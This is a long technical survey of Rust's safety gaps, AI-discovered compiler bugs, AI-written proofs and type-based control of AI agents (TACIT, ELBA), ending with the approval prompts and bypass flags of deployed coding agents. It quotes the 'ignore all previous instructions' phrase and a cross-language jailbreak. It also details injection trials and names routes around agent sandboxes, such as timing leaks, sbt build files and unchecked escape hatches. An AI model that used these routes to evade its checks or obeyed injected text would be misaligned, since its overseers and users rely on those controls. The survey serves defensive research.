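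Rust's checks do very little against a malicious package. Any Rust function can read a file or send data over the network without an unsafe block, because these are ordinary operations in the standard library. A package can also include a build script, which runs on the developer's computer with the developer's permissions before the package is compiled. Banning unsafe blocks doesn't prevent any of these actions. Memory safety limits the memory that code can access, but the code can still access every file that the user can.

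For decades, Java's Security Manager could guard against hostile libraries by denying code access to files or the network. Browsers used it to confine applets, but few programmers used it elsewhere, including on servers, because someone had to write out the permissions for every library. Oracle permanently disabled it in Java 24, in 2025.

### Misplaced trust in Rust's standard library

Rust's proofs and its reviewers both rely on the standard library, and most counts of unsafe code assume it is correct. In November 2026 Microsoft's FORGE Lab reported memory errors in it, including some that safe code could trigger. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) describes the search, which used an AI system called Hyenas. Bae had earlier led the work on Rudra, the tool that found many incorrect claims that data could be shared safely between threads. Georgia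 Tech reports that Rudra scanned 43,000 packages and found 264 previously unknown memory errors, two of them in the standard library.

FORGE investigated three patterns of misplaced trust in unsafe code, one of which is trusting other code not to panic. When a Rust program panics, it normally goes back through the functions it was in and frees their values before it stops. Suppose a library function takes an item out of a list, calls a user-supplied function, and then puts a replacement in the gap. If the user's function panics, the clean-up may find two owners for the same item and free it twice. A panic is therefore a safe way to stop only if all the unsafe code it passes through has left its data in order.

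Unsafe code may also rely on users having implemented their types correctly. Years before, Bae had reported a fault of this sort in the standard library function that joins several strings into one. The function read each piece's text to work out the total length, reserved the memory, and then read the text again to copy it. A badly written type, even one with no unsafe code, could return a shorter text the second time, leaving part of the result filled with whatever had been in memory before. The Rust project fixed the function in 2021.

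In the third pattern, code assumes that the underlying system works correctly. A library might call the operating system to fill a block of memory and then rely on the number of bytes it reports. That number is almost always right, but a faulty driver or an unusual file system could make it too high, and the library would then treat unfilled memory as data.

These findings are in tension with the results of a long effort to prove the same library correct. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* reports that volunteers and automatic tools verified 989 of its functions against formal contracts. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* adds that this work had found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, only mistakes in documentation and specifications, and counts this in favor of the library's existing tests.

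FORGE's results make that look too generous. The most likely explanation is that the two efforts examined different kinds of code. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* lists generic functions, which must work with any type a user supplies, among the main problems that verification tools have not solved. FORGE's second pattern involves user types that misbehave, and user code is a common source of unexpected panics. A few of the contest's proofs do cover every possible caller, including one for 19 functions of the linked list, but they require a more demanding kind of logic.

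### Faults in the compiler and in Linux's verifier

Anthropic also tried informal proofs on much larger claims, including the claim that safe Rust is type-safe. A single bad program that the compiler accepts is enough to refute that claim. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model found several dozen faults.

One of the counterexamples is five lines long and reads memory that the program has already freed. In a certain kind of array expression, the compiler fails to detect that one part frees data that another part has just created a reference to. Rust developers traced the fault to April 2019, when the compiler switched to its current, more flexible method of working out how long a loan lasts. That change allows a program to borrow an element, write to it, and then grow the vector. On 3 December 2026 the fault was still open, though a contributor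 was working on a fix.

A checker can have such a fault for years because wrongly accepted programs are much harder to notice than wrongly rejected ones, which programmers complain about. Regehr and Livinskii (2021), in *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool*, ran into the same difficulty with Alive2, which checks whether a compiler's optimisations preserve the meaning of a program. To test it for missed alarms, they needed pairs of programs that looked alike but behaved differently. They generated a random function, changed it slightly, and ran both versions to confirm that the results differed. If Alive2 then approved the change, it had missed an alarm.

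Rust's list of open soundness faults has about 178 entries. In October 2026, jsnell reported another in *struct's lifetime requirements can be bypassed via covariant field assignment*. This fault lets a program put short-lived data into a type that requires data lasting for the whole run.

The model had even more success with the eBPF verifier in Linux. Linux lets programs load small pieces of code into the kernel, for example to filter network traffic or measure performance. A memory error in the kernel endangers the whole machine, so the verifier first works through the code's possible paths and tracks what values each variable could hold, much as Java's bytecode verifier does. It rejects code that might access memory it shouldn't. Anthropic's model found more than 100 soundness faults, cases in which the verifier would approve code it should reject. Linux developers have patched at least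 one that received a vulnerability number.

How much these faults matter depends on who writes the code. Rust programmers seldom write expressions like the one in the five-line program, and nobody seems to have reported the fault in seven years of use. Anthropic calls the Rust faults bugs, not vulnerabilities in the traditional sense. Rust's checker is meant to catch the mistakes of programmers who want a correct program. The verifier has to stop code that may be hostile, and an attacker will look for the odd cases that honest programmers seldom meet. Many Linux distributions limit the danger by letting only privileged users load such code. An AI agent working against a type checker could act more like an attacker, even without hostile intent, if it keeps trying variations until one compiles.

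People still had to check what the model found. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, is not a Rust expert, so he asked developers who are to confirm the five-line program before he filed it. Other candidates are waiting for the same check, because he didn't want to flood the Rust project with poor reports.

### How Rust and C count flaws

In June 2026 Jakub Beránek, a Rust developer who writes as Kobzol, pointed out that C and Rust programmers assign blame for memory errors differently. If a C program passes a bad pointer to a library function and corrupts memory, C programmers say the caller misused the function. In Rust, a function not marked unsafe must be safe for every caller, so the same error is a bug in the library. Reports like those above can therefore make Rust look less safe than C, which has no comparable list of soundness faults.

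The string-joining fault, for example, received a vulnerability number, although it could only do harm in a program with a type that returned different results for the same call. Under C's convention, the programmer who wrote that type would have been at fault, and nobody would have filed a report against the standard library. C's string-length function, `strlen`, reads past the end of the string's memory if the caller forgets the marker that ends the string, and no one counts that as a flaw in `strlen`. C compilers also have no list of memory-unsafe programs that they wrongly accept, because C has never required compilers to reject them.

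So counts of published vulnerabilities in Rust and C libraries aren't directly comparable, because the Rust count includes interfaces that somebody could misuse, whether or not any program does. If this affected Google's comparison for Android, it made Rust look worse than it was. The convention also gives maintainers a reason to fix a function once, whereas in C every caller has to avoid misusing it.

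The argument explains why there are so many reports, but it doesn't make the faults harmless, because a program that reads freed memory does so no matter who is to blame.

### What depends on memory safety

Another reply concerns the many failures that memory safety doesn't prevent. CHERIoT's *I don't care about memory safety*, an essay from a project that builds CHERI into small devices, compares memory safety to addition, which is useful because people can build other things on it. Memory errors account for 70% of vulnerabilities, but the essay's main reason for wanting memory safety is that one such error can undo every other guarantee in the program. A private variable stays private, and a constant stays constant, only if no stray write can reach it. A mathematical proof about the code also depends on memory safety, because it assumes that memory changes only in the ways the program describes.

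This answers the complaint that Rust did nothing for Cloudflare or against arrayref. Memory safety doesn't supply a permission check, but a permission check is unreliable without memory safety. In the earlier example, an overflow turns an ordinary user into an administrator.

The essay criticizes safe languages just as strongly, saying their guarantees come "with asterisks" because they hold only as long as nobody uses an unsafe block or calls C. It also rejects memory tagging, because an attacker can guess a 4-bit tag one time in 16. An attack that needs three correct guesses would succeed against one user in 4,096. The essay puts that at about five million out of two billion users, but the correct figure is roughly half a million. The project's goal is hardware that confines each component, including old C code, to the memory that others have explicitly shared with it, so that someone can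 list what a downloaded library can reach. Such compartments would have helped against a malicious package, provided the developer had given it few rights.

The essay is right that one memory error can, in principle, void everything else. In practice, the number of errors and what surrounds them matter a great deal. Android's allocator, for example, made the overflow in CrabbyAVIF harmless. The essay also expects that consumer operating systems won't be able to rely on CHERI hardware until at least a decade after ordinary versions of it go on sale.

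### Proofs written by AI

The remaining reply is that proof, which can cover both kinds of gap, is rapidly becoming easier to produce. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (December 2025) forecast that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He argued that a model that writes nonsense does no damage here, because a small, reliable program checks every proof and rejects the invalid ones.

Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported proofs for 123 open-source libraries, made with the company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that pass an input to a library and check whether it crashes. The researchers turned each test into a mathematical statement that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, for every input under 64 MB. Fuzzing can't establish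 this because it tries only some of those inputs. Claude wrote a proof of each statement, and the proof checker Rocq, formerly called Coq, checked it. The work covered 239 tests and took a few weeks.

The proofs came to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a typical program has 18,000 machine instructions and 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. No person will read them or needs to. Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

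This gives C code a guarantee that previously required another language or special hardware, and nobody had to rewrite the libraries. Each proof also covers a whole program, so no unproved C code shares its memory, which avoids one of the weaknesses of proofs that the CHERIoT essay describes. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) lists the guarantee's assumptions. The program must run in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, which few ordinary computers use. The proof covers only the functions that the test calls. It also applies to only one compiled program, so a changed program needs a new proof, whereas a type checker examines whatever code the programmer writes next.

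Other groups have begun to lift some of these limits. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents an end-to-end proof for a program on x86, the usual type of processor in PCs and servers, which is considerably harder to model. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) goes beyond crashes and describes AI agents that proved security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app, as compiled for the Arm processors in most phones. One of these properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read old messages. Signal's library is mostly Rust, but no type checker could have established forward secrecy. The proofs run to 6.5 million lines, but they rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust.

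Mistakes can now go unnoticed in those 26,000 lines. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is stating what a program should do and modelling the system it runs on. Their company sells help with this work, but a simple example supports their argument. kirancodes, in *who watches the watchers*, quotes a theorem about a compression library proved correct in Lean, which says that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. That theorem would also hold for a library whose two functions returned their input unchanged. It also leaves open what the decompressor does with a file that the compressor never produced, which is the kind of file an attacker would send.

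Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to name the property proved instead. He finds a bug report easier to trust than a proof, because anyone can run the failing example, while a mistake in the definitions can make a valid proof worthless without any visible sign. Anthropic's researchers guarded against such a mistake in another part of their project, where Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it followed a formal description of the language. To check whether the description was right, they ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 programs on which they differed were all known edge cases.

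## 2022 to 2026: AI constraints move from training into typed languages

Before 2026, developers relied mainly on training to stop models from causing harm. Some researchers compared this to the long effort to protect C programs without changing the language. An agent that acts by writing code produces a new program for almost every task, so nobody can prove each one correct in advance, but a type checker is fast enough to check each one just before it runs. In 2026, two research groups built systems that do this, one in Scala and one in Haskell, and measured how much the checking limited what agents could get done.

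### Fine-tuning and patched C

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of how to respond to requests. For safety, the examples include harmful requests paired with refusals. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025) argued in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that safety fine-tuning repeats the history of C, where each new defence blocked known attacks but left similar ones open.

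The main comparison is between prompt injection and memory corruption, because neither C programs nor language models keep instructions strictly apart from data. In both cases, someone who should only supply data can take control. From September 2022 to July 2024, the phrase "ignore all previous instructions" could make OpenAI's leading models disregard a developer's instructions.

The comparison also fits the gaps that patching leaves. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused to list the tools needed to break into a car when asked in either English or Japanese, but it answered when the Japanese question ended with a request to reply in English. Williams-King and colleagues suggest that the safety training had examples in each language but none with a question in one and an answer in the other. A stack canary has a similar gap, since it guards the return address but misses an overflow that only changes a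 nearby variable. Attacks on a model are also easier to produce than defences, because an attack is just text that a second model can generate, while a defence takes research and more training.

The comparison with C is less convincing as a case against patching. Williams-King and colleagues write that decades of work on securing C had little success, but canaries and randomised addresses did make attacks harder. Safety training has also improved. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran 105 standard injection attacks against each of four recent models, and all four resisted every attack even with no policy in force. They also note that OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. As with C, old attacks stop working, but a determined attacker finds new ones.

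The lasting remedy for memory errors was a language that excludes them. Nobody has an equivalent for the model itself, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. In SQL injection, an attacker types SQL, the language of database queries, into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the query and the data separately, so that the database never reads the data as an instruction. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and advises developers to use ordinary software outside the model to limit what the whole system can do.

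In C, non-executable memory separated instructions from data but left ordinary data exposed. Safe languages limited which memory each piece of code could access. The systems of 2026 limit an agent's actions in a comparable way, without changing the model.

They had two main forerunners. In April 2023 Simon Willison, a programmer who had helped to name prompt injection the year before, proposed splitting an agent into two models, one that has tools but never sees untrusted text and one that reads the text but has no tools. CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google and ETH Zurich, builds on this idea. Its main model writes a complete program before reading any data, and a special interpreter for a small part of Python tracks where each value came from as the program runs. An attacker's text therefore can't change the plan, but the agent also can't change it in response to useful information it reads.

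### TACIT: a secret that only pure functions may touch

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the Scala system, TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types). Martin Odersky designed Scala, which usually runs on the Java Virtual Machine.

A TACIT agent submits Scala code to a compiler instead of calling tools directly. If the code passes the compiler's checks, it runs and the agent receives the result. Otherwise, the agent receives the error message and can try again. The code can reach files, other programs and the network only through a small library, which provides capabilities. To read files, for example, the code requests a folder and gets a capability that is valid for one block of the program. Scala's compiler rejects any attempt to carry the capability out of that block, much as Rust's compiler rejects a reference that outlives the value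 it borrows. While the code runs, the library checks the actual file paths and refuses any outside the folder.

Older capability systems stopped there. In TACIT the compiler also tracks capabilities, by listing in a value's type the ones it can use. A function that takes some text and writes it to the file `f` has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `Unit` means it returns nothing of interest. A function of type `String -> String` has no list, so it can't use any capability. Such a function is pure, meaning it computes a result and has no other effect on the world.

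This makes it possible to let an agent work with a secret that it must not reveal. The following lines are adapted from the paper's examples and assume that the code already has permission to read the folder:

```scala
val key = readClassified("/secrets/api-keys/github.txt")
val tidy = key.map { k => k.trim }
key.map { k => println(k) }
```

The first line reads a password-like key and returns a `Classified[String]`, a sealed container with the text inside. The container's `map` operation applies a function to the contents and seals the result in a new container. It accepts only pure functions. Removing the spaces around the key is pure, so the second line compiles. The function on the third line prints, which requires the output capability, so its type lists that capability. `map` requires an empty list, so the compiler rejects the program. When an agent tried this in a test, the compiler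 reported that the capability "cannot flow into capture set {}", where `{}` is the empty list.

The same rule rejects a function that would write the key to a file or send it over the network. The function can't request a new permission either, because that also requires a capability. If the agent prints the sealed container itself, it sees only `Classified(****)`, while the user's screen shows the contents.

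A sandbox, which confines a program to certain files and network addresses, wouldn't stop this kind of leak. The agent is allowed to read the secret file and to send data to the company that runs its model, and a sandbox doesn't track whether the data it sends came from that file. Java's Security Manager had the same gap, with no rule about what a library did with a file it was allowed to read.

Suppose a user wants to know how two confidential contracts differ. A model in the cloud writes a program to compare them but has no access to the contracts. The program compares them inside sealed containers and passes the differences to a second model that the user trusts and that has no tools. The second model returns a sealed summary, which the program saves to a file for the user. A hidden instruction in one of the contracts could, at worst, spoil the summary.

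The arrangement depends on the second model keeping nothing between requests. The compiler cannot check what the model's server stores, and treats the function that calls the model as pure because the library declares it pure. Rust's compiler likewise accepts the declarations of C functions without checking them.

### What TACIT's trials measured

Odersky and colleagues built a test project with a folder of keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 injection attacks, for 120 trials. In another 11 trials the user was the attacker, and either asked for the secrets outright or posed as someone entitled to them, such as an administrator in an emergency. They ran all 131 trials on two models, once with the secrets in sealed containers and once in plain text.

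With the containers, neither model leaked anything. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept the secrets in 98.5% of trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 91.6%. Both of Claude's failures involved a user posing as someone else. MiniMax failed against three injections and eight of the 11 malicious users. Training therefore protected much better against injections than against malicious users, and its protection varied between the models, while the compiler's did not.

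The trials are good evidence that plausible attacks on a model don't get past the type checker. They are weaker evidence about attacks on the checker itself, because the paper's attacks either try to persuade the model or give it ready-made code that reads the secret files, and none involves looking for a fault in Scala's compiler. AI has found dozens of such faults in Rust's compiler, which is much more widely used. The underlying type system has machine-checked soundness proofs, but Odersky and colleagues say that a proof for the subset of Scala that agents use is still to come. Scala's documentation describes capability tracking as "highly experimental and unstable".

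The second question was whether agents do worse when they have to write checked Scala. One benchmark, τ²-bench, simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. The baseline agents called the same tools in the usual way, one request at a time.

| Model | Airline, usual tools | Airline, Scala | Shop, usual tools | Shop, Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
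| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

The agents did slightly better in Scala every time, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. Odersky and colleagues credit the clearer structure of the data and the compiler's error messages. Some of the gain may come from writing code, which lets an agent combine several steps in one request, and the comparison can't separate that from the effect of types. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real programming problems, MiniMax's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. That difference of five problems could easily be chance, though the researchers suspect that some programming work is more natural for agents with an ordinary command line.

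### ELBA: effects and labels

Zhou and colleagues call their Haskell system ELBA. Developers write the entire application in Haskell and call the model as if it were a function. At each call, ELBA determines what type of result the surrounding code needs and asks the model for a Haskell expression of that type. It checks the answer, sends any error back for another attempt, and runs the expression once it passes. Haskell infers types with a method descended from Milner's algorithm. For example, if the application asks an agent to "parse this" and then sorts the results by year, Haskell infers that each result must be a date, and ELBA passes that requirement to the model.

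Haskell's types also record effects, which are interactions with anything outside the computation. An expression of type `Int` can only compute a whole number. Anything that reads a file or runs a command has `IO` in its type, and so does every larger expression that performs that action. Suppose a website offers an AI calculator whose result must be an `Int`, and a visitor types "delete all files on the server, then compute the factorial of 5". The model may well write a program that does both, but the type checker rejects it because deleting files requires `IO`.

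Most agents need some effects, so a developer can define a narrower effect type than `IO`. In one example, an agent compiles bibliographies, and every entry has to come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The developer defines an effect type called `BibIO` with three operations, which search the database, fetch an entry and add an entry to a file. Adding an entry requires a value of type `Trusted Bib`, which only the fetch operation can produce. The agent can still use any code to sort and filter the entries, but it can't add a reference from memory to the file.

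On 100 bibliography tasks, none of ELBA's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier. An ordinary agent with the same model and a web search tool got 19 of 1,002 wrong. Much of that difference probably comes from ELBA's agent copying entries from a database, which the ordinary agent could also have done. The types ensured that ELBA's agent never skipped that step, but they couldn't ensure that the papers were relevant.

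For information-flow rules, Zhou and colleagues reused LIO, a Haskell library from 2011 with published soundness proofs. LIO attaches a label to data that records who may see it and which sources have influenced it. A running computation also has a label, which sums up everything it has read so far. In this example, a program fetches a web page and tries to pass it to the user:

```haskell
badWrite = do
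  content <- httpGet "http://phony.com/data"
  writeToUser content
```

After the second line, the computation's label records that phony.com has influenced it. The example's policy lets only more trusted computations write to the user, so LIO stops the program at the third line. LIO makes this check at run time because the label depends on what the program has read. The type checker guarantees that every read and write goes through LIO, so no program can avoid the check.

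An agent under such a rule would lose most of its powers as soon as it opened a web page. To avoid that, it can give the page to a subagent, a second call to the model that runs in isolation. The subagent returns a sealed, labeled answer, and the main agent keeps its powers as long as it doesn't open it. The main agent can pass a sealed message to a sending function, which checks the label to determine whether the message may go to the intended recipient. Unlike the model that reads untrusted text in Willison's design, an ELBA subagent can have tools, but the labels limit how it uses them after it has read something.

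Zhou and colleagues also prove that adding agents to a language doesn't weaken what its type checker guarantees. Suppose that in some language every program *e* that passes the checker with type *t* has a property *P*:

if ⊢ *e* : *t*, then *P*(traces(*e*))

Here traces(*e*) is the set of all sequences of visible tool calls that the program *e* can make, and *P* might be that no tool call writes outside a certain folder. The theorem is that *P* still holds when *e* contains calls to agents. The proof replaces each agent call with ordinary code that requests a program from the model, checks its type and runs it. That program may call further agents, but each level has a smaller depth limit, and a call at depth zero returns nothing, so the replacement ends. The result is an ordinary program with the same type and the same tool calls, and *P* holds for it by assumption.

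The proof allows the model to return any program, so the result doesn't depend on how developers trained the model, provided the checker is sound. ELBA's guarantee also covers the whole application, while TACIT checks only the code that the agent submits. But ELBA requires developers to write the whole application in Haskell, whereas many existing agents can connect to TACIT without modification.

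### What a strict policy forbids

ELBA's main test used the part of the AgentDojo benchmark that simulates the office chat service Slack. Its 21 tasks and five attacks make 105 pairs, and every model resisted the attack in all of them. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated what would happen in the worst case, if an attack did take over a subagent. Whenever a subagent read text containing the attack's marker, the system replaced the subagent's task with the attacker's text. They ran each pair seven times, for 735 trials per model.

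| Model | Attacks resisted, with policy | Attacks resisted, without | Tasks done, with policy | Tasks done, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 735 | 425 | 351 | 523 |
| Opus 4.8 | 735 | 460 | 312 | 557 |
| GPT 5.4 | 735 | 621 | 338 | 558 |
| Sonnet 5 | 735 | 540 | 294 | 494 |

No attack succeeded with the policy on, while up to 42% did without it. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted 29 successes across all the runs with the policy on, but in each one the agent had only opened a fixed web address, and the researchers found no harm when they checked the cases by hand.

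The policy also reduced the number of completed tasks by 33% to 44%. The drop was about as large when nobody attacked, so the attacks don't explain it. In the runs without attacks, the four models completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks with the policy and 14 to 18 without it.

TACIT's small changes in score and ELBA's large losses measure different things. In the customer service tests, TACIT's agents received ordinary data, with nothing sealed, so their scores show how much writing typed code affects performance, which is very little. ELBA's agents also had little trouble with typed code. They averaged 0.13 retries per run because of type errors, and only seven of 2,688 runs failed because the model couldn't produce code that compiled. With both systems' policies off, ELBA completed about 15% more tasks than CaMeL, whose model writes a form of Python. In TACIT, between 0.3% and 8% of the agents'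 code needed another attempt, depending on the model and benchmark domain, and the compiler took less than a second.

The major drawback comes from the policy. Under ELBA's rule for Slack, an agent that reads something has no more authority afterwards than the source of what it read. David C recommends almost the same rule. Suppose a user asks the agent to invite a new colleague whose email address is on the company's website. The agent can only do this if the web page determines whom it invites. An attacker who edited the page would influence the agent in the same way, and a rule about where data came from can't distinguish the attack from the legitimate use. Milner's type checker rejected some harmless programs for a similar reason.

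TACIT's results on the same benchmark support this explanation. Its agents, which received messages and web pages in sealed containers, completed 40.0% of the Slack tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47.6% with o4-mini. ELBA's agents completed 40% to 48% with the policy on. The close match must be partly luck, because the models and attacks differed. Odersky and colleagues also give no score without the containers. But in the trials with the secret folder, which also used the containers, Claude completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks and MiniMax 90.0%. A user who wants a summary of a confidential report doesn't need the report to go anywhere else. The containers therefore hardly interfere with work unless it requires the forbidden flow, in which case they interfere a great deal.

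Better design can reduce the loss. With policies enforced and attacks present, ELBA completed roughly 1.5 to 2.3 times as many tasks as CaMeL, because ELBA's agents can decide what to do next after reading something. It also took about three times as long to run, since each of these decisions requires another call to the model.

Developers of C programs rarely accepted a defence that slowed their programs by more than 5 to 10%. It is much harder to persuade developers to adopt a policy that stops an agent from completing a third or more of the tasks it otherwise would, particularly when the models already resist the standard attacks by themselves. The loss might be smaller in practice, since a system could ask a person about blocked actions instead of abandoning the task. Zhou and colleagues suggest using policies this way, so that people need to approve only the actions that the policy doesn't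 clear as safe.

### Library code that the checker takes on trust

Both systems restrict the agent to part of an existing language, because Scala and Haskell have features that would let code bypass the checks. In Scala, a type cast can make the compiler treat a value as having a different type, and so stop tracking which capabilities it uses. Scala's manual page for the restricted version, *Safe Mode*, lists the features that agent-written code may not use, including unchecked casts and reflection.

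Libraries still need some of those features. A library author can therefore mark a module `@assumeSafe`, which lets agents call it although the compiler hasn't checked it under the same rules. The module below, adapted from an example in the manual, asks the user before sending an email:

```scala
@assumeSafe
object AskFirst {
  def send(message: Email) =
    val allowed = userPrompt(s"Send this? $message")
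    if allowed then Mailer.send(message)
}
```

Agents can't call `Mailer` directly, so they can send mail only with the user's consent. But nothing forces the module's author to ask for it. If someone deleted `if allowed then`, the module would still compile, and every agent could send mail freely. The wrong length in Rust's `split_at_mut` caused the same kind of failure. Odersky and colleagues also make the comparison with Rust, and say that a proof like RustBelt's could in principle justify such modules.

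According to *Safe Scala*, an introduction to the feature by the consultancy VirtusLab, the restricted language doesn't let an agent use `@assumeSafe`, since the agent could then mark its own code as trusted. A Rust team can similarly ban unsafe blocks from a package. The reusable part of TACIT's own library is about 1,000 lines, few enough for one person to review. The trusted base also includes the compiler, the Java Virtual Machine and most of Scala's standard library, which are harder to review.

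Haskell's best-known escape hatch is `unsafePerformIO`, a function that performs any effect and returns the result with a pure type. With it, the AI calculator could delete files and still appear only to return a number. Zhou and colleagues rely on a restricted form of the language to exclude such features. *Safe Haskell*, a page in the manual for Haskell's main compiler, GHC, explains that library authors can mark a module as Trustworthy, which means the same as `@assumeSafe`. A stricter setting accepts these modules only from packages that the user has chosen to trust. Java's "integrity by default" policy also leaves this decision to the user. Haskell's stricter setting, however, is off by default, because it stopped programs from compiling on some people's machines even when they had no interest in the guarantee.

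The restricted form of Haskell works only if someone remembers to exclude every dangerous feature. *Deprecating Safe Haskell, or heavily investing in it?*, a developers' discussion from December 2022, mentions one, DerivingVia, that nobody excluded until May 2021. It had been in the compiler since 2018. Richard (2021), in *Safe Haskell?*, had already proposed removing the scheme, complaining that busy volunteers had to maintain hundreds or perhaps thousands of lines of delicate code. The scheme survived, but Java's Security Manager, which also had few users, did not. If many developers begin to run agents in Haskell, the maintainers will have a stronger reason to maintain the restricted language.

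### What the types don't cover

Neither checker can verify that an agent's answer is right. A TACIT agent can summarise the wrong contract or cancel the wrong flight without breaking any rule about capabilities. It can also repeat something false that it has read. The one attack that succeeded against TACIT in AgentDojo planted praise for a hotel in another hotel's reviews. The agent booked the hotel the user asked for but quoted the reviews, and the benchmark counted the quotation as a successful attack. No secret leaked, and the policy allowed the user to see public reviews.

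Secrets can also leak through timing. A pure function can't print a key, but it can take longer to finish when the first bit of the key is 1. An agent that measures the delay learns that bit, and could learn the next one the same way. Odersky and colleagues don't include timing leaks in their guarantee. Errors could also leak secrets, and the Scala compiler doesn't track errors because almost any operation can fail. TACIT instead catches them at runtime, and hides their messages when they occur inside a sealed container.

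The largest gap is external commands. A TACIT agent with the right capability can start programs from a list its user has approved, and the type checker can't control what those programs do. Odersky and colleagues advise keeping the list to specific safe commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical. One of their example commands is `sbt`, which builds Scala projects. An `sbt` build file can contain Scala code, which `sbt` runs without TACIT's restrictions. An agent that can edit the build file and then start `sbt` can run any code unless the sandbox stops it.

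## 2025 and 2026: approval prompts, bypass settings and outside tools in deployed agents

TACIT and ELBA check a whole program before it runs, whereas commercial coding agents mostly check one action at a time. The model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a call to an outside service, and the software around the model runs it, refuses it or asks someone to approve it. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both do this with approval prompts, rules, sandboxes and a second model.

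### How the agents limit actions

An approval prompt shows the user a proposed action and waits for a yes or no. At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but needed approval for every write, shell command and network request, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. That was the simplest defence available, and it suited a product for developers, who can usually tell what a shell command will do.

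Users can replace some prompts with rules. In Claude Code, an allow rule such as `Bash(npm test)` lets that one command run without a prompt, and a deny rule blocks a command in every mode. Codex has similar rules that match the first words of a command.

Claude Code can also run shell commands in a sandbox. The operating system enforces the limits, through either the sandbox built into macOS or a Linux tool called bubblewrap. By default, commands can change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. The limits also apply to any program a command starts, so they would confine a build tool that runs code from a file the agent has edited.

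The newest method is approval by a second model. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing the project usually need no approval, and a classifier judges most other actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't sway the classifier, and hostile text on a web page doesn't reach it directly. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

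The defaults below are those for interactive sessions in late 2026, from the documentation of Anthropic and from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves risky actions | a second model | the user |
| Sandbox for shell commands | optional | on |
| Flag that turns approvals off | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` |
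| What that flag leaves in place | deny rules and a few prompts | no sandbox, no approvals |

### How carefully people read the prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most proposed commands are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it judges. But Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so they evidently examine plans more carefully than single commands.

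Anthropic also tested people's attention in a coding study with 1,053 hired professional testers. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

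The testers weren't risking their own projects, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also had a reason to publish results that favoured its new default. But even people who caught three times as many dangerous commands would have missed more than half of them. Low stakes also can't easily explain why the testers got worse during the session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout.

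Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in bypass mode, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program to run, which amounts to allowing everything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, along with one settings file that always let Codex start another copy of itself with every check turned off.

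People seem to lose patience with approval prompts as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Anthropic adds that experienced users interrupt a running agent more often. Some of them apparently watch for problems instead of approving each step, but watching gets harder when several agents run at once.

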